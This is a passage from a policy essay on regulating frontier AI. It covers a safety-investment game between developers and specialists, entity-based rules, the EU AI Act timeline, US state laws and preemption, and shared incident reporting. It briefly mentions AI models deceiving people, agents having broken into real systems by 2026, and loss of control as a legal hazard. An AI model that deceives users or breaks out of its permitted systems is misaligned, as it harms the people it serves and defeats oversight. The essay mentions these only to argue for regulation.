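Bargaining doesn't remove the problem. In one example, the companies choose the revenue split that maximizes their total profit. A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the specialist raises the developer's share from 50% to about 88%, and safety still falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

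Better-placed rules can prevent this. A minimum of 0.25 for the developer requires only what it would have done anyway, but stops it from leaving all the work to the specialist. Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist double the product's safety, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation.

The companies could not reliably get the same result through a private promise. If the developer kept its promise and reached 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

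A strong minimum for the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any increase in costs would drive it out of business. In this simple version, safety falls because the rule is weak, and the choice of which company to regulate mostly affects who pays. The model is therefore an argument only against weak sector rules.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they set a minimum just below the unregulated level and mainly burdened the specialist. In a separate example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields.

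The model relies on the strong assumptions that regulators can measure safety with a single number and punish every violation, and that customers pay more for a safer product. It also assumes that the specialist can add any safety the developer leaves out, which is doubtful for catastrophic risks. A medical software company probably can't remove an AI model's knowledge of pathogens or its tendency to deceive people, so even a strict rule for that company might fail.

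The assumption about customers could make a weak rule seem more likely to backfire than it is. A hospital may pay little extra to prevent pandemics that would mostly start elsewhere. Developers might then invest very little in preventing them even without regulation, so a weak rule would have little investment to reduce. The model also doesn't apply to rules such as DNA screening, because a DNA supplier isn't adapting anyone's AI.

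### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based regulation, triggered by a company's spending, because they see problems with rules on models and rules on uses.

They think training compute is becoming a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it used more compute to think about a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly used too little compute for California's proposed SB 1047 to cover it. Compute is also getting harder to count. Legislators would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Legislators could instead regulate models found to behave dangerously, but a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous behaviour.

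Some dangers, such as sabotage by an employee, don't come from a single model. Many small models could also work together on something that none of them could do alone.

Rules on use have different problems. Customers can't easily detect deception that a model learned in training, and they may be the people it deceives. These rules can also burden far more people. Under the Texas bill HB 1709, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the ad.

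Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI to banking. Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but supervisors watch the whole bank because a mistake by the bank can make its products risky overnight. Similarly, an AI developer keeps changing its systems and has to defend them against new attacks.

This comparison works well for models that run on the developer's own servers. But an openly released model is more like a drug in this respect, so supervising the company after the release would achieve much less.

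Regulating companies also has practical advantages. The group of leading developers changes more slowly than their models, and only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Regulators wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because a company could report regularly on everything it was training, storing or using. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, but the options they mention range from publishing information and appointing a chief risk officer to inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

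A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one. Cheaper models from smaller companies may also become dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer to this. They recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which is partly a job for sector regulators.

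Other triggers would cover some of the companies that a spending test misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several, including a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities and its number of commercial users. Counting users would identify a cheap model that thousands of hospitals depend on. It would miss a developer that used its best model only internally, though a spending test would probably cover that developer. A law meant to address both dangers may therefore need more than one trigger.

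### How good are the replies?

One objection to general duties is that they are too vague to enforce. California and New York require large developers to review risks before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines that word. Kwon and Casper also describe how a company could retrain a system every day and judge each change too small to report, even if together the changes produced a very different system.

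These are good reasons to write better rules, but not to leave developers unregulated. Legislators could define extensive use by what a system has permission to change, and require companies to compare the current system with the version they last fully assessed. Sector rules can also contain vague language, such as the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The reply that developers can't foresee every use is stronger. The maker of a chatbot can't know how each hospital will set it up, so the hospital and its regulator should be responsible for that. But a developer doesn't need to know the final use to protect its model's weights, isolate dangerous tests or check whether a model deceives people. The reply therefore limits which duties developers should have, but they still need some.

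Critics also fear that speculative risks will distract governments from known ones. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Ritchie and colleagues describe later critics who thought frontier regulation would focus on speculative national security risks and centralise power.

Officials have limited time, so this is a fair objection to rules that would help only against a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI. But it is weak when applied to rules on containing AI agents during tests, because agents had already broken into real systems by 2026. The concern about centralised power is stronger, because a regulator with authority over a few companies could misuse it, for example by favouring one with friends in government.

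The last reply is that a central regulator might lack expertise, a concern Ball and Ramakrishnan share. But existing regulators often lack it too. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, identified a shortage of AI expertise as an obstacle to the country's sector-led approach. Building one expert team to oversee five to ten companies should be easier than building a team at every sector regulator.

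The UK's AI Security Institute shows that governments can recruit good people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that it worked as fast as a technology startup. The institute tests his company's models, so he isn't a neutral judge. Those tests are also voluntary, whereas a regulator would sometimes have to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

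## How can sector rules and general law be combined?

Most governments already combine sector rules with some kind of general law. The EU's AI Act applies across civilian fields but uses lists of sectors and products to decide which systems must meet its strictest requirements. The United States has no general federal AI law and relies mostly on sector regulators, but some states have added duties for frontier developers. Governments that write new rules on general-purpose AI tend to make existing institutions responsible for them. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the responsible bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

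The practical problem is how to divide responsibility so that some authority can act against each serious danger without every company having to answer to several authorities.

### How the EU's AI Act combines them

The Act has four main parts. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It sets requirements for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. It adds requirements to existing safety law for products such as lifts and medical devices. Finally, it places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

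In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The dates are now:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
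| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

In infrastructure, the EU AI Act covers AI used as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Omnibus, software that only improves efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A program that reduces a grid's energy losses might therefore be exempt from the requirements, but one that decides which districts lose power in a shortage probably would not be.

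An exemption for older systems makes the delay more serious. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and companies may keep selling new units of the unchanged system. A private grid operator could install AI in November 2027 and run it for years without ever having to meet the requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Product laws often exempt old equipment, but this exemption gives companies an incentive to install infrastructure AI just before the deadline.

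The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating developers in its duties for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

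Developers don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American regulator appears to have comparable authority over frontier models.

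### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315. The New York and California laws share thresholds for their main duties (10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue) and for what counts as a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). But New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

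These laws are horizontal, since a developer has the same duties whether its customers are banks or farms. But they define catastrophe partly by specific hazards, as a sector rule might: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by the model, and loss of control. The 2024 senators' framework did not include loss of control.

Naming the hazards in a law helps developers know what to test for, but it also leaves gaps. For example, a model could misread a sensor and cut off a region's electricity in winter, which could kill more than 50 people. California's law would probably not treat that danger as catastrophic, because the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. A grid regulator could still address it, which is a good reason to have both sector rules and general law.

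Developers may also have to judge the same accident by two sets of definitions. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that California's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterpart in the EU.

### Will federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws through pre-emption, but as of early December 2026, it has not done so for frontier AI. The main attempts have been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

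President Trump's December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on its theory that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, but neither the order nor the request repeals any state law.

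The White House framework of March 2026 says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children. This division of labour makes sense only if Congress itself regulates development, because otherwise it would remove laws like SB 53 without replacing them.

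Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to fill that gap in June with a discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft's definition of catastrophe was almost the same as California's.

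Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

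*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the main arguments from a debate on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, warned that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

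Schruers's argument is much weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the main duties in California and New York do not apply to small developers. Fiefia's objection to the freeze is convincing, since new models can bring new dangers within months. A floor would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter. A state might, for example, set a shorter reporting deadline than Congress but require reports on fewer kinds of incident.

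The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not law either. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke the accord might suffer bad publicity but would not face a fine under it, and complying does not excuse a company from any state law.

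### One model in three fields

Suppose a large developer sells the same frontier model to three customers. A defence ministry uses it to analyse missile warnings, a biotechnology company uses it to design proteins, and an electricity company uses a version adapted by a software supplier to control part of the grid.

The first table shows who would be responsible in the EU once the infrastructure requirements apply in December 2027.

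| EU | Missile warning | Protein design | Grid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer tests the model, and the ministry tests the warning system | The developer tests the model | The developer tests the model, and the supplier tests the grid system |
| Who approves the use? | The ministry | Nobody approves the software, but a biosafety authority may have to approve the laboratory work | The supplier checks its own compliance, and the electricity company decides to install the system |
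| Who reports an incident? | The ministry, under its own rules | The developer | The developer, the supplier and the electricity company, to different authorities |
| Who can stop it? | The ministry | The AI Office can recall the model, and a biosafety authority can stop the laboratory work | A national authority can withdraw the system, and the AI Office can recall the model |

The United States relies more on voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, evaluates models for national security risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes that it works through voluntary agreements with developers.

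| United States | Missile warning | Protein design | Grid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The Pentagon, and CAISI if the developer agrees | The developer, and CAISI if the developer agrees | The developer and the electricity company, and CAISI if the developer agrees |
| Who approves the use? | The Pentagon | Nobody approves the software | The electricity company |
| Who reports an incident? | The Pentagon's rules and contracts decide | The developer reports critical safety incidents to California | The electricity company reports major power failures to federal and industry bodies, and the developer reports critical safety incidents to California |
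| Who can stop it? | The president or the Pentagon | The company itself; a funding agency can also withhold money from federally funded work | The electricity company, and grid authorities can order it to change how it operates |

Grid control has the most duplication. After a major failure in the EU, the electricity company would have to send its cybersecurity authority a first warning within 24 hours. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the software supplier would normally have 15 days to report to a national AI authority, ten days if somebody died, or two days if the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer might also have to report to the AI Office.

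The Act's definition of a serious incident uses the word "irreversible", and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats that definition. A literal reading could exclude a huge power failure that engineers repair the next day. The two-day deadline would then not apply, even though other grids might be running the same faulty software.

The AI Act tries to reduce duplicate reports. If the supplier already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the Act requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. But the electricity company may have such a duty when its supplier doesn't, in which case both would still report. This duplication is partly useful, because the electricity company knows what happened to the power supply and the supplier may know what the software did. If the company using the system can't reach the supplier within 24 hours, it takes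 on the supplier's reporting duties, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Protein design has the opposite problem, because neither the EU nor the United States approves the software. That is reasonable for most protein research, which is harmless, but it makes the other safeguards more important. The EU can recall a dangerous model but does not yet require every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The United States requires screening for federally funded buyers, but no regulator there can recall such a model.

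The ministry that uses a missile-warning system also tests it, approves it and investigates its failures. General AI laws don't correct this because they exclude the military. Legislators can ask questions in classified hearings, but the ministry can switch the system on without anyone else's approval.

There is also a gap between the three uses. Suppose the ministry discovers that an update makes the model misread sensor data. The grid system may have the same flaw, but the ministry has no clear duty to warn the electricity company and may have classified the finding.

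### A central technical body

The grid regulator and the biosafety authority could each hire a team to study the model, but both would need the same scarce experts. A central body could test the model once, share the results and help each regulator interpret them for its field. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and a permanent legal basis.

If every regulator relies on the same central test, they will all miss whatever it misses. Sector regulators should therefore keep running their own tests of the complete system, as a nuclear regulator would.

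A central body also needs a way to turn its findings into action. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on what they discover. One remedy would be to require a sector regulator to act on a serious warning within a fixed time or explain in writing why it had not.

The EU has a slower version of this for systems that the AI Office supervises. If a national authority suspects a violation, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Four months may be acceptable for poor record-keeping but is far too slow when a chatbot is helping people make weapons.

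The central body and the sector regulators could also write different kinds of requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI safe, with specific rules, such as a required test. Specific rules are easier to enforce but become outdated sooner. The paper recommends that governments begin with principles for frontier developers, supervise those developers closely and add more specific rules as knowledge improves.

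In the example, a general law could require the developer to look for dangerous flaws without prescribing every test. The grid regulator already knows which voltages are unsafe, so it could set exact limits immediately. This combination seems better than writing both kinds of rule at the same level of detail. But principles depend on capable supervisors, and regulators often have limited expertise and information.

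### Shared incident reports

Neither California nor the EU has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and neither requires companies to report near misses, according to the comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. A flaw in a widely used model could therefore cause minor incidents in many fields before anyone noticed the pattern.

Suppose that a flaw causes, on average, one minor incident every two years in each of ten sectors, and that the incidents are independent. Each sector's regulator opens an investigation if it sees at least three incidents in a year. The chance that at least one of the ten regulators investigates in a given year is about 13%. If all ten sent their reports to one office that used the same rule, the chance would be about 88%.

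These numbers are invented, and they leave out the reports about unrelated faults that the central office would also receive through pooling. If the office simply counted reports, it would open many pointless investigations. Every report should therefore identify the model and its version, which a sector regulator might otherwise have no reason to record.

Sharing has other drawbacks. A database of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to hackers, and companies might report fewer near misses if officials used the reports to punish them. Governments could limit access to the database and protect companies that report promptly, without excusing recklessness. A defence ministry could send a warning that gave only the model's version and the type of error. But an enemy might still learn something about the ministry's warning system from that, so the ministry would probably keep some failures secret.

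### Deciding which authority leads

When a system fails, each authority may expect another to act. The European Union's Omnibus reduces this risk by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems whose model and application come from the same company or group. Exceptions include infrastructure, products with their own safety law, and some systems used by police, border authorities, banks or courts.

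If the developer in the example had built the grid system itself, a national authority would supervise the system and the AI Office would supervise the model. This puts grid safety closer to people who understand grids. But the two authorities might disagree about whether a failure came from the model or from how the developer connected it to the grid. It would help if either authority could order a temporary halt within its own powers and the cause were settled afterwards.

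Switching off the model suddenly can also be dangerous. It could cause the power failure the regulator wanted to prevent, or leave a ministry without part of its missile warning. The customer therefore needs a tested fallback before it installs the model, whichever authority leads.

The EU has chosen another solution for machinery. The Omnibus takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Manufacturers will then be able to follow one law for the whole machine. However, officials have to copy the AI requirements into machinery law and may have to update the copy whenever they improve the original. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people well enough to replace particular duties in the AI Act. This could remove unnecessary paperwork, but it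 would create a new gap in protection if the Commission wrongly treated a law as equivalent.

American legislators have not agreed even among themselves on who should lead on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Agencies have similar reasons to resist a lead authority, which could take away some of their power and budget.
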